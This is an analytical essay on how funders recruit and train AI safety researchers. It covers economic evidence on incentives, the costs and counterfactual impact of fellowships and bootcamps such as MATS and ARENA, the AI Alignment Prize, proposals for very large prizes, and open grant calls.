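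Few Black students in the United States studied engineering while employers discriminated against them and historically Black colleges offered few courses in it. When the barriers fell, businesses and foundations worked with these colleges to create programmes in engineering and computing. The number of Black graduates entering engineering rose substantially, especially from the six colleges that led the effort. Freeman and Salzman report this from a study by Catherine Weinberger, who also found that graduates in these fields did better in the labour market than graduates in other occupations. Students had needed both a course they could take and an employer who would hire them, so it would make little sense to credit the increase to only one of these.

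*Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (2019), by Alex Bell, Raj Chetty, John Van Reenen and colleagues, compares financial incentives with early exposure to innovation. Its central idea is that money can't influence people who have never considered becoming inventors. Earlier work had shown that children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors themselves. For the 2019 paper, the researchers linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million American inventors and found that the top 1 per cent received more than 22 per cent of all inventors' income.

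Bell and colleagues built a model of career choice to fit these facts. In the model, a tax cut has no effect on people who never came across invention as children. It doesn't change the decisions of the most successful inventors either, because their rewards are large enough that they would choose the career anyway. Programmes such as mentoring have more effect, since they can bring in talented people who would never have thought of inventing. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for these predictions, so the paper gives a reason to test such programmes but doesn't prove that they work.

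Much the same argument supports introductory AI safety courses, especially for students who don't know the field exists. It is weaker for machine-learning students at leading universities, many of whom have already heard the case for AI safety and chosen other work. Childhood exposure may also influence people more than a course taken at 22.

### What carries over to AI safety

The table lists what the main studies measured. Funders of beginners' courses most need to know how money affects entry into a field, but none of these studies isolates that effect.

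| Study | What changed | Main result | Response measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee | Federal research spending | Scientists' wages rose, most of all in defence-related work | Higher pay |
| Myers | Grant money for chosen topics | A small change of topic took four times the expected funding | Switching |
| Freeman and Salzman, on petroleum engineers | Starting pay | Five times as many graduates in about ten years | Entry, plus switching between degrees |
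| Dugoua and colleagues | Energy research budgets | 2 to 4% more dissertations for 10% more funding | Entry and switching together |
| Freeman and colleagues | Value of a fellowship | 8 to 10% more applications for a 10% higher stipend | Applications, some of which lead to entry |

The dollar figures are the least likely to carry over to AI safety. A biologist who changes topic may need new instruments and trained staff. A machine-learning engineer who starts testing language models for dangerous abilities can keep most of her tools, and mainly needs computing power and a good research question. If switching were as hard as it is in biomedicine, it is very unlikely that any of the consultancies in the trial by Schons and colleagues could have done good safety work within three days. However, carrying out a defined task is easier than choosing one's own research direction.

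Myers's finding that closeness matters more than money is more likely to hold. A funder could expect more from a modest offer to people who already study how models fail under attack than from a generous one to people who work on computer graphics. The effect faded after four to five years. The NIH might be disappointed when scientists return to their old subjects, but an AI safety funder who thinks the next few years matter most could be content with four to five years of work on current systems, provided the funder didn't count these scientists as permanent recruits.

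AI safety training often takes months, while a petroleum engineering degree takes several years. Shorter training lets people respond to new jobs sooner and lets funders cut back before too many people are in training. That should make the swings smaller than in engineering, but only for jobs that a bootcamp or fellowship can prepare someone for, not for senior posts. Short training can still produce a glut if one or two donors fund most of the jobs and then change their plans.

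Outside pay is a harder problem. Freeman and colleagues measured stipends against the earnings of college graduates, so a fellowship becomes less attractive when other employers raise pay, even if the stipend stays the same. A $60,000 stipend is 50 per cent of a $120,000 outside offer. If the offer rises to $150,000, the stipend falls to 40 per cent of it, and the funder would have to pay $75,000 to restore the ratio. For someone with a $600,000 offer from an AI company, raising the stipend by a tenth closes about 1 per cent of the gap. The NSF estimates come from students with much lower outside pay, so it would be a mistake to expect the same increase to bring 8 to 10 per cent more applications from people with such high offers.

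Many people enter AI safety because they think the work is important, and they will accept less money to do it. Higher pay therefore adds fewer researchers than it would in petroleum engineering, because more of the money goes to people who would have joined anyway. But a graduate with debts and no savings may be unable to take an unpaid place, however much she wants it. The first $30,000 of a stipend could determine whether she can accept, while the next $30,000 would make little difference.

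## What training programmes cost and where their participants went

Training someone for AI safety research can cost from a few hundred pounds to more than $100,000. In the cheapest programmes, people read about AI risk in their spare time and discuss it online, while in the most expensive they do research for four months and an AI company pays for their time and computing. Programmes often report that a high share of their alumni now work in AI safety, but they rarely show how many would have entered the field anyway.

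In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters looked for evidence on this question at 17 programmes. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave its full cost per outcome. ML4Good, a bootcamp organiser outside the 17, responded by publishing an assessment that included its survey response rate and full cost per outcome, and it aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. The Center for AI Safety has modelled the costs of its student programmes.

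### How many people the programmes train

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, slightly more than Kairos and Constellation estimate. According to 80,000 Hours, they expect only about 300 people to finish fellowships in other kinds of work.

Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to research that Żurek had not yet published. Some also take fewer people than they have room for. Acceptance rates are a little higher at two of the best-known programmes. MATS, a research fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London, made offers to about 120 of its about 2,200 applicants (5.5 per cent) for summer 2026. ARENA, a London bootcamp, offered places to between 5 and 6 per cent of its 571 applicants this spring.

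An applicant's chance of getting in somewhere is better than these rates suggest. Someone who applied to five programmes that each took 5 per cent would have a 23 per cent chance of at least one offer, if the decisions were independent. They aren't, because strong applicants get several offers, but rejected applicants do try elsewhere. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a fellow's account of being rejected by the Astra and OpenAI fellowships, and then by eight of the nine MATS research groups on the application. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the 2,200 summer applicants said they had applied before. Adding up the applications to every programme would therefore count many people several times.

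Thomas-Walters estimates that funders have spent at least $70 million on these programmes so far. Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's team for this kind of work, says the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. That sum also paid for conferences, student groups and other projects.

### Introductory courses

BlueDot Impact's courses give people a reading list on AI risk and a small online group to discuss it with. In 2022 the team that now runs BlueDot accepted 342 of 450 applicants to its alignment course, at a cost of £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. The team later looked up every student online and surveyed them. Eighteen had been working on AI safety when they applied, and by early 2024, 123 were working on it more or less full time.

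If the course deserves credit for all 105 newcomers, each cost about £1,400. But 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plan, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. Dividing the cost by 20 gives about £7,500 each.

Both figures are uncertain. Some of the 85 might have given up without the course, which would make the higher figure an overestimate. ChatGPT came out between the two counts, and some of the 20 may have changed their plans because of it. The £7,500 covers only the first step, and other funders paid for any bootcamp or fellowship that followed.

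BlueDot has since raised $35 million, and it now says that 25 per cent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters points out that BlueDot doesn't define these roles or say how many graduates the percentage refers to. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the 2022 course, has written that people sign up because they are already interested, so the organisers can never know which of their later steps the course caused.

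Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey suggests that people often entered the field through friends and local groups. Bergal reports that of 329 people asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 82 named a university group and five named the online version of the AI safety course. The course was fairly new then, and student groups used similar readings, so some people who named a group may have learned the material in that group.

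### Technical bootcamps

ARENA brings programmers and scientists to London for five weeks. They build a small language model from scratch, study its internal workings, train systems that learn by trial and error, and design tests for dangerous abilities. They work in pairs with help from teaching assistants, and ARENA provides housing. The 26 people who finished in June 2026 estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average.

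A residential course saves participants less than five weeks, but it also helps many people finish who never would on their own. One participant told ARENA that the course had mainly supplied the structure and motivation to do the work at all. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* reports that TARA, a part-time programme that teaches the same curriculum in weekly Saturday sessions, asked its participants how likely they would have been to finish it alone. The 19 who answered gave an average of 41.8 per cent, and nine of them said 30 per cent or less. They may have underestimated their chances because they had just enjoyed finishing it with help, and finishing a curriculum isn't the same as entering the field.

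When the course ended, six of the 26 had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, all offered before the course began. Another six were being considered for jobs, and two of those said ARENA had led to this. Eight more were applying and five planned to.

Six of 26 ARENA graduates had jobs. The course may have made them better at those jobs, but it did not get them hired, so they do not count as its recruits. Eight of the 26 had already worked or held fellowships in AI safety when they arrived. The course may do more for the 13 who were applying or planning to apply, but that will not be clear for a year or two.

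### Part-time research projects

AI Safety Camp puts people into small teams, each with a more experienced person leading a research project. The camp now runs online and part time, so people can try safety research before deciding whether to leave their jobs. It commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy whose directors had attended the camp. The assessment's figure for the cost per new researcher is the most carefully explained for any of these programmes.

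Arb looked up the publications of 101 people who attended three online camps. It found 21 who had published on AI after the camp but not before, not counting the camp project and anything that grew from it. After Arb removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, eight people (7.9 per cent of the 101) had plausibly changed direction after the camp. Its final estimate was 5 to 10 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence.

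A camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, depending on how generously it is run. A $60,000 camp that produces five new researchers costs $12,000 per researcher, and a $300,000 camp that produces ten costs $30,000 per researcher. Arb used these two figures as its main range. The cost per researcher would be $6,000 if the $60,000 camp produced ten, and $60,000 if the $300,000 camp produced five.

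The survey answers can also be read more harshly. Of the 24 people who replied, four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, it was pivotal for four out of 249 people, or 1.6 per cent, and the cost for each of them rises to between $37,500 and $187,500.

Arb's publication test misses engineers who do useful work without publishing. It also counts people who would have started publishing anyway, because Arb had no comparison group of similar people who didn't attend the camp. Arb didn't judge the quality of the research either. It did compare the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that had paid people at a rate of about $53,000 a year while they taught themselves. Even if every grant had produced a new researcher, the main estimates of the camp's cost per new researcher would still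 be lower.

Many people go on from the camp to MATS. If both programmes count the same researcher as someone they brought into the field, their combined total is one too high, and each programme's cost per recruit leaves out what the other spent.

SPAR, which Kairos runs, also offers part-time research with a mentor, entirely online. It admitted about 300 people in one recent round, roughly three times as many as a MATS cohort. It can grow more easily because it doesn't provide stipends or housing. Comparing budgets leaves out much of what the programme requires, because participants give up their evenings or some of their earnings to take part.

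### Full-time fellowships and doctorates

A MATS fellow spends 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor from an AI company, a charity or a government institute. In summer 2026, MATS provided each fellow with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, housing, meals, travel and a research manager.

MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years. It says that about 80 per cent of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, and that around 10 per cent have co-founded organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Żurek notes that the 80 per cent figure covers people who attended before 2025. She warns against assuming that other fellowships have similar results, since MATS is unusually prestigious.

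Astra, a fellowship run by Constellation in Berkeley, is similar to MATS but selects somewhat different people. Żurek spent six months there learning to run AI safety programmes. She says she can't imagine getting into that work from outside the community without something like Astra, though she had organised effective altruism groups before joining.

AI companies have begun to run their own fellowships. BusinessToday's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* puts the American stipend at $3,850 a week for four months, with about $15,000 a month for computing. The total is roughly $125,000 per fellow, before counting the mentors' time. The stipend is equivalent to $200,000 a year, so for many fellows it is closer to a salary than to student support. More than 80 per cent of earlier fellows produced a paper or other public result, so Anthropic gets research for its money even if the fellows then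 leave the field. OpenAI's first fellows started in September 2026 and will stay until February. They receive a stipend, computing and mentoring, and OpenAI expects each of them to produce substantial work, such as a paper or a dataset, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).

A doctorate costs far more than any of these. Arb estimated that supporting an American graduate student costs about $60,000 a year, or $300,000 over five years. If the student works on safety, part of that money pays for safety research.

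A charity that pays for someone to spend five weeks at ARENA in London often benefits from years of scientific training that somebody else funded. Twelve of the 26 participants this summer held or were working towards a doctorate, some in subjects as distant as neuroscience and particle physics. Funders also benefit from earlier training when a student interrupts a PhD to join a programme. According to Bergal, Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, paused his PhD in machine learning to join MATS in 2023.

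| Programme | Length | Cost per place | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot alignment course, 2022 | Part time | £440 | BlueDot's own figure per student |
| AI Safety Camp | Part time | $600 to $3,000 | The camp's budget, shared among 100 people |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $27,000 | Stipend and computing, without housing, meals, travel or staff |
| Anthropic fellowship, 2026 | Four months | About $125,000 | American stipend and computing, without mentors' time |
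| American doctorate | About five years | About $300,000 | Arb's yearly estimate for a student, times five |

### Why a conversion rate is not an effect

A hypothetical fellowship admits 100 people at $40,000 each, for a total of $4 million, and 80 of them work in AI safety a few years later. That is $50,000 per added researcher if none of the 80 would have entered the field otherwise. If 60 would have, the fellowship added only 20 people, at $200,000 each. If 20 would have, it added 60, at about $67,000 each.

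Let c be the cost per place, p1 the chance that a participant enters the field with the programme, and p0 the chance that the same person would have entered without it. Then

cost per additional researcher = c/(p1 − p0)

The conversion rate that programmes publish is p1. In the table, p1 stays at 80 per cent and a place still costs $40,000. All the figures are illustrative.

| Would have entered anyway (p0) | Added per 100 participants | Cost per additional researcher |
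|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | $50,000 |
| 20% | 60 | $67,000 |
| 40% | 40 | $100,000 |
| 60% | 20 | $200,000 |
| 70% | 10 | $400,000 |

A programme with a low conversion rate can still cost less per additional researcher if p0, the share of participants who would have entered the field anyway, is also low. Suppose another fellowship, at the same price, recruits people who have barely heard of AI safety. Only 30 per cent of them enter the field, but just 5 per cent would have done so without the fellowship. It pays $160,000 for each additional researcher, which is less than the first fellowship pays if 60 per cent of its fellows would have entered the field anyway.

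Selection makes this a practical concern. ARENA looks for applicants who are likely to pursue AI safety, and MATS says it deliberately chooses the strongest people it can find. Both policies are reasonable, but they raise the chance that participants would have entered the field anyway (p0) as well as the chance that they enter it after the programme (p1). Thomas-Walters suggests that a programme may be reporting its success at selecting people as its effect on them.

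She also points out that a new entrant may take a job from someone just as good, as happens when the number of posts is fixed. If that happened half the time, every figure in the last column would double. This is most likely with junior jobs, where thousands of fellows compete.

The formula undervalues a programme that mostly helps people enter the field sooner. If every fellow would have joined anyway but joins six months earlier, p1 equals p0 and the programme has added no researchers. But each $40,000 has still bought an extra half-year of research, at a cost of $80,000 per year. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, so MATS should publish how much time it saves them as well as where they end up.

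### What is known about who would have entered anyway

Chris Clay assembled more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, the largest such collection in the field. His figures also suggest that around 80 per cent of alumni stay in AI safety. He called the share who would have entered the field without a fellowship "The Golden Egg" and asked others to work on it, but Thomas-Walters couldn't find anyone who had.

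Programmes do have their participants' opinions. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 78 per cent of respondents said that a publication of theirs would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme. Someone who answered "possibly" may have had only a slight doubt that the paper would have appeared anyway, and the combined figure does not show how many had stronger doubts. Ten per cent said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months.

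In the same survey, 30 per cent said that they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects these people would have entered the field anyway. That may be so, but their answer is better evidence about the stipend than about the fellowship, because they may have wanted a mentor badly enough to work unpaid. If 30 per cent of a cohort of 120 would attend unpaid, MATS spends $540,000 on stipends that don't change who attends. It would struggle to identify these people by asking, though, because new fellows would soon learn to say they needed the money.

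Another of Kidd's arguments for a low p0 is that MATS pays less and carries less prestige than options such as a job at a leading safety organisation, so the best applicants would presumably take one of those if they could. This is a good reason to think many fellows couldn't have got such a job that summer. They might still have got one a year later, after studying on their own or attending another fellowship.

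MATS asked alumni again in 2025 how it had helped them. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A reference can get someone hired without making them better at research. If it mainly helps one good applicant beat another, the field gains little. But it may save an employer weeks of searching, or lead one to fill a post it would otherwise have left empty. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are more likely to have answered, and treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact.

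The founders are the most persuasive cases. Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland, another alumnus, thinks the research agenda of his organisation, Timaeus, would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later. Even one successful organisation that would not otherwise exist could justify funding many places that made no difference, because it goes on to hire others. However, founders may have had the initiative to start something without the programme.

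### Alumni who went into general AI development

The skills that ARENA and MATS teach are also useful for making AI more capable, and some alumni take jobs doing that. In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent of the 72 respondents were working on alignment and one person (1.4 per cent) was working on AI capabilities.

Only 46 per cent of alumni replied to the survey. The true share working on alignment could therefore have been anywhere from about 36 per cent, if none of the others were, to about 90 per cent, if all of them were. People who have joined a product team at an AI company may be less willing to answer a safety programme's survey. MATS's longer-term career records show about eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, while the survey answers imply more than 50 to one. Later cohorts or different definitions could explain some of the gap. If 80 per cent of alumni work in safety, a ratio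 of eight to one means that about 10 per cent work on capabilities.

Defenders of training programmes reply that the safety field is so much smaller than the capabilities field that it gains more from each new person. Suppose there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sent 500 people to each field. The ratio would fall from ten to one to seven to one, even though half the graduates had gone into capabilities research. But the ratio is only a good measure if each safety researcher can offset the work of a given number of capabilities researchers. If what matters is how soon dangerous systems arrive, 500 more capabilities researchers could do harm that the ratio doesn't measure.

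Here too, it matters which participants would have gone to an AI company anyway. An engineer who was already heading to one before her fellowship takes up a funded place, but the fellowship did not cause her to go there. A physicist who joined the same company after learning machine learning at a safety bootcamp adds to the capabilities workforce because of the bootcamp, and a funder should count her against the programme.

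### What narrowly rejected applicants could show

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who were narrowly admitted to a programme with those who were narrowly rejected. Selection is imprecise, so luck should mostly decide which of these applicants get in, and the two groups should otherwise be similar. In one exercise she cites, a senior researcher compared his early ratings of 60 junior researchers with his later ones. The average had barely changed, but individual ratings had typically shifted by more than a point out of ten, and he had first rated one of the two strongest performers below average.

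An evaluator could make the comparison using existing records. Programmes already have applicants' scores, and a LinkedIn profile usually shows whether someone works in AI safety 18 months later, so the evaluator wouldn't need a survey. The programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their data this way.

MATS's summer 2026 selection would suit the method. MATS scored applicants to its largest research track on research skill (50 per cent), technical ability (35 per cent) and soft skills (15 per cent), and sent about the top 600 to the final stage. An evaluator could compare applicants ranked 551 to 600 with those ranked 601 to 650. Most people in the final stage don't get a place, so the evaluator would have to divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in the chance of getting one. If reaching the final stage raised the chance of a place by 10 percentage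 points and the chance of a safety career by two, the estimated effect of a place would be 2/10, or 20 percentage points.

The main difficulty is small samples. Suppose that 70 per cent of 60 narrowly admitted people later work in AI safety, against 55 per cent of 60 who were narrowly rejected. Chance alone could easily produce this 15-point difference, since its 95 per cent interval runs from about −2 to 32 points. With 600 people in each group, the interval would narrow to between 10 and 20 points. At $40,000 a place, the cost per additional researcher would then be between about $200,000 and $400,000. No single programme has that many people near its cutoff, so Thomas-Walters wants several to pool their records.

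The result would apply to people near the cutoff, so it would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60. It could miss most of a programme's value if that value comes from a few exceptional fellows. Someone who works with ML4Good objected that its bootcamps exist mainly for the best three of about 15 participants, and that those three are never close to rejection. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, because a small change in an exceptional researcher's career may be worth more than a large change in an average researcher's.

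Rejected applicants also go to other programmes. If MATS rejects someone who then attends Astra and gets a safety job, the comparison will show that MATS made no difference to her career. That is the right answer for a funder deciding whether to expand MATS, but it would mislead a funder deciding whether to support fellowships at all, because the applicant might not have entered the field if both programmes had rejected her.

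Some readers of the audit suggested a lottery among the strongest applicants, which would give better evidence about the fellows who matter most. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows, and that a weaker cohort would waste scarce mentoring when there may be only a few years left before AI matches human abilities. He added that the most important results take six to 18 months to appear. The comparison of near misses avoids the objections about mentoring because it changes nobody's admission, and using records from 2024 would avoid the wait. A programme could still make the comparison privately and publish it only if the results look good, so another reader recommended that evaluators publicly register their definition of success before anyone sees the data.

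## What prizes, grants and job offers have attracted

Funders have offered prizes of a few thousand dollars, grants of up to $5 million and salaried jobs for work on AI safety. Several have published how many people applied as well as how many got the money, which makes their records better in that respect than those of the training programmes. But a list of winners doesn't show which of them would have done the research anyway.

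### The AI Alignment Prize

Vladimir Slepnev and Zvi Mowshowitz, with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, ran the AI Alignment Prize on LessWrong from November 2017 to the end of 2018. People submitted articles on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and the organisers paid for the ones they thought best. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists the entries, winners and payments for each of the four rounds. The last column is the average payment per entry.

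| Round | Entries | Winners | Money paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The average payment per entry rose more than fivefold while the number of entries fell by three quarters. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano say in *Announcement* that they had planned to give away $5,000 in the first round but paid $15,000. The first round's entrants, about 40 people, could therefore expect an average of only $125 each, so money can hardly have been the main attraction.

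Mowshowitz and Slepnev named the last winners in *Announcement* and ended the prize because participation kept falling. In the comments, one organiser predicted that entries would keep falling. A reader replied that they should level off, since each remaining entrant would have a better chance of winning. The organiser answered that nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was the stronger incentive, and that it would shrink with every drop in entries. Entries had fallen only from 12 to 10 between the last two rounds, so the reader may have been right, but the organiser also wanted to stop because he didn't enjoy working on a project that wasn't growing.

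A second reader counted 16 awards (LessWrong's figures add up to 17) and found that every winner either worked on alignment full time or had financial support that left them free to concentrate on it. He had not entered because he had a job and expected a competitive entry to take about a month.

One of the winners disagreed. When he wrote his entry, he was researching molecular design and finishing his coursework, and he developed the idea in his spare time, for perhaps five to ten hours a week. A follow-up piece took him about 13 hours. So at least one winner worked mainly in another field. However, he had developed the original idea for an application to CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley. He seems to have done the work in the hope of a place there, and won the prize for it afterwards.

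Some entrants described what they would have done without the prize. One said that her essay on a mathematical research programme would probably not exist, or would have appeared much later, because she disliked publishing anything without theorems. Another had considered writing more for the money but didn't. A third had stopped paying attention to the prize because the winners mostly seemed to be people who would have done the work anyway. These comments suggest that the prize changed what a few people wrote and when, but none of the three described changing careers.

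The entrants who dropped out matter more to a funder who wants to enlarge the field. About 30 fewer people entered the last round than the first. One reader guessed that they were newcomers who had tried once, seen how polished the winning entries were and given up. If so, the contest attracted people a recruiter would want, then discouraged them and offered no mentor or smaller award to keep them going. An organiser suggested that the novelty wearing off could also explain part of the fall.

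Readers proposed several changes. One wanted to split the prize into a prestigious award for the best work and a separate fund that paid out whenever an entry was good enough. The fund would subtract whatever the author had already received for the same work, so someone with a $4,000 grant who won $5,000 would get $1,000. Salaried researchers would usually get nothing, and the money would go to people without other funding.

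Another reader thought the organisers had stopped too soon. If a few exceptional people produce most of the valuable research, a funder should expect to spend the first year rewarding those who are already active, until others trust that the money will still be there after six months of work. The funder would have to promise to keep paying, and couldn't easily withdraw that promise if the entries were poor.

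By the end of the discussion, one participant, apparently an organiser, had concluded from experience that a prize for the best work wasn't the best use of the money. He wrote that beginners needed gradual rewards and that a push mechanism, a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring, might work better than a pull mechanism like the prize.

### Later contests

The ELK prize, a larger contest, attracted far more people. It asked for ways to make an AI system report what it knows, even when its supervisors can't check the answer. According to LessWrong, it received 197 entries and paid $274,000 to 32 winners. That is about $1,400 per entry, less than in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, which attracted only ten entries. The larger total may have made the ELK prize more visible, and entrants had one well-defined problem to work on. The field had also grown by then, so the difference in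 entries doesn't isolate the effect of the money.

Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions for its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, which invited arguments about when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. Open Philanthropy wanted to test its own beliefs, so the number of submissions is weak evidence about recruitment. Alongside the contest, it gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a report on a forecasting tournament that had ended in October 2022, five months before the contest began. An award like this can encourage similar work, but it can't have caused the tournament.

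### The proposal for billion-dollar prizes

The AI Alignment Prize offered too little to replace anyone's salary. *Pulling on AI safety with money* recommends prizes thousands of times larger. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and it answers the question of what its author would do if put in charge of the OpenAI Foundation.

Its plan starts with a contest to gather ideas for a long list of results that would make AI safer. Experts would then decide what each result is worth, perhaps by dividing play money among the results. One hypothetical valuation is $1.2 billion for automating circuit tracing, the laborious work of finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. Lawyers, economists and forecasters would check that each result could be written into a contract, and the funder would then promise to pay whoever achieved it.

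The appeal to a funder is the same as in the vaccine programme, where donors didn't have to guess which firm would succeed. The essay's example is a cheap security measure that, in independent forecasters' judgment, would reduce the risk of model theft by a set percentage. The author doesn't know which organisation could invent one. A funder giving a grant would have to choose an organisation, and would lose the money if the choice was wrong.

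Teams competing for a prize bear the financial risk themselves. Suppose ten equally good teams each spend $2 million on a $30 million prize that only one can win. The average team makes a profit of $1 million, but nine of the ten lose their $2 million. A company might accept those odds, but a researcher with rent to pay can't compete without savings or an employer to support her. The AI Alignment Prize had this problem on a small scale. Even in its best-paid round, an entry that took a month earned $2,000 on average.

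According to the essay, investors would pay the teams' costs in return for equity, as they do for other risky companies, so salaried engineers could take part without risking their own money. In the example, an investor who backed all ten teams would spend $20 million and collect up to $30 million. But investors back a team only if they trust the funder to pay and can judge the team's chances. They would have no reason to back an unknown student with an interesting idea, so this arrangement favours people with a record of success.

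The essay also concedes that winners may leave the field once they have the money. That may not matter to a funder who wants a particular security measure, but one who wants a larger workforce should count only the people who stay, including those from losing teams.

### Deciding who has won

A large prize also needs a clear rule for deciding who has won. In the Netflix Prize, teams tried to predict how customers would rate films, and the organisers measured the error on ratings that the teams hadn't seen, so everyone could agree on the result. After three years, three teams merged and won $1 million.

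According to the essay, XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large technology competitions, changed the rules of one competition partway through, and many teams dropped out. Several finalists then met the numerical criteria but failed a subjective assessment, and XPRIZE awarded no grand prize. Those teams lost their investment even though they had done what the written rules required. Investors who saw this would presumably demand better terms next time or stay away.

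Some alignment problems have a reliable measure of success. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, organisers hid faults in neural networks and could check who found them. But a commenter on the essay objected that many alignment problems have no such measure. A prize for detecting deception in general would be harder to design. The judges would need models that they knew to be deceptive, and would probably have to train them specially. A team could then win with a method that recognises traces of that training but would miss a model that had learned to deceive on its own.

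The same commenter thought that where a good measure exists, AI systems may already be able to do the research by trying one approach after another and checking the score. The essay's author replied that AI systems do well when each small improvement raises their score, but badly when they get no signal until the whole problem is solved. The author therefore suggests offering prizes for goals that are easy to recognise once reached but give no such signal along the way, such as a mathematical proof that a model has some desirable property. Judges could check such a proof objectively, but few alignment problems are yet clear enough to state as theorems, and stating them takes senior researchers, who are already in short supply.

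Designing good rules for a prize costs little compared with the prize itself. The essay puts the cost of planning the $1.5 billion vaccine commitment at $1 million to $2 million, an estimate its author got from the AI model Claude. It also reports that Coefficient Giving and the charity evaluator GiveWell each spent about $100,000 on contests for ideas and received 150 and 49 good submissions, respectively. A funder could test the first step of the plan for about $100,000 before committing a billion dollars.

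### Open calls for grants

The funder of a project grant pays before anyone knows whether the research will succeed, so people without savings can take part. Applicants describe what they would do, reviewers choose among them, and the winners receive money for salaries, computing and other costs. Most applicants get nothing, but they have spent time only on a proposal, not on the research itself.

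In 2023, OpenAI announced one of the first large open calls, the *Superalignment Fast Grants*, with help from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The program offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Academic laboratories, charities and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI required no experience in alignment and said it especially wanted to bring new people into the field.

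The University of Virginia's *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next generation AI systems* reports that OpenAI received 2,700 grant proposals and funded 50 of them, or 1.9 per cent.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar call, the Alignment Project, with governments, companies and charities. It launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and later contributions raised this to £27 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before reviewers chose 60.

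Four AI companies and several philanthropists set up the smaller AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, now manages the fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals.

| Call | Applications | Grants | Share funded | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | 2,700 | 50 | 1.9% | $200,000, if OpenAI spent the full $10 million |
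| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | About 7% | About £450,000 |
| AI Safety Fund, later group | Over 100 | 11 | At most 11% | Over $450,000 |

These rates are close to those of the fellowships. MATS, for example, made offers to 5.5 per cent of its applicants. But a grant proposal usually takes longer to write than a fellowship application, so rejected applicants lose more time. If each of the 2,650 unsuccessful proposals to OpenAI took two days, applicants spent 5,300 working days on them, or about 24 years of one person's work. Some applicants will have reused their proposals elsewhere.

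Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) tried to make applying easier in its 2025 call for technical safety research. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Its *Request for Proposals* asked applicants for 300 words first and told them to expect an answer within two weeks. Only those with a promising idea had to write a full proposal. Grants would usually be between $50,000 and $5 million, and could pay for anything from access to a company's models to a new research organisation. New academics could ask for money to start a laboratory, which might influence what a group of students worked on for years.

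### How many of the applicants were new

All three larger calls invited newcomers. Open Philanthropy encouraged researchers who had barely thought about its topics to apply. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* also welcomed people just beginning to explore the subject. When the institute announced the results, it gave the number of institutions and countries but not how many applicants or winners were new to alignment.

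Most applicants to OpenAI's call seem to have come from outside the field. The call received 2,700 proposals when, on the estimates quoted earlier, the technical field had only several hundred full-time researchers. Even if each of them had applied twice, more than half the proposals would probably have come from other people.

But an application shows only that a researcher wants the money on the terms offered, and those terms may require little change to their work. A machine-learning professor can describe a project she had already planned as alignment research. Part of the project funded by the University of Virginia's $200,000 grant compares training data written by people with data generated by AI. That comparison is relevant to controlling advanced systems, but machine-learning researchers also study it for reasons unrelated to safety.

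Open Philanthropy's count would be even harder to interpret, because the funder asked people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. It described the call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for funding. A low bar is a good way to discover ideas, but the number of short proposals would overstate how many people were ready to change their plans.

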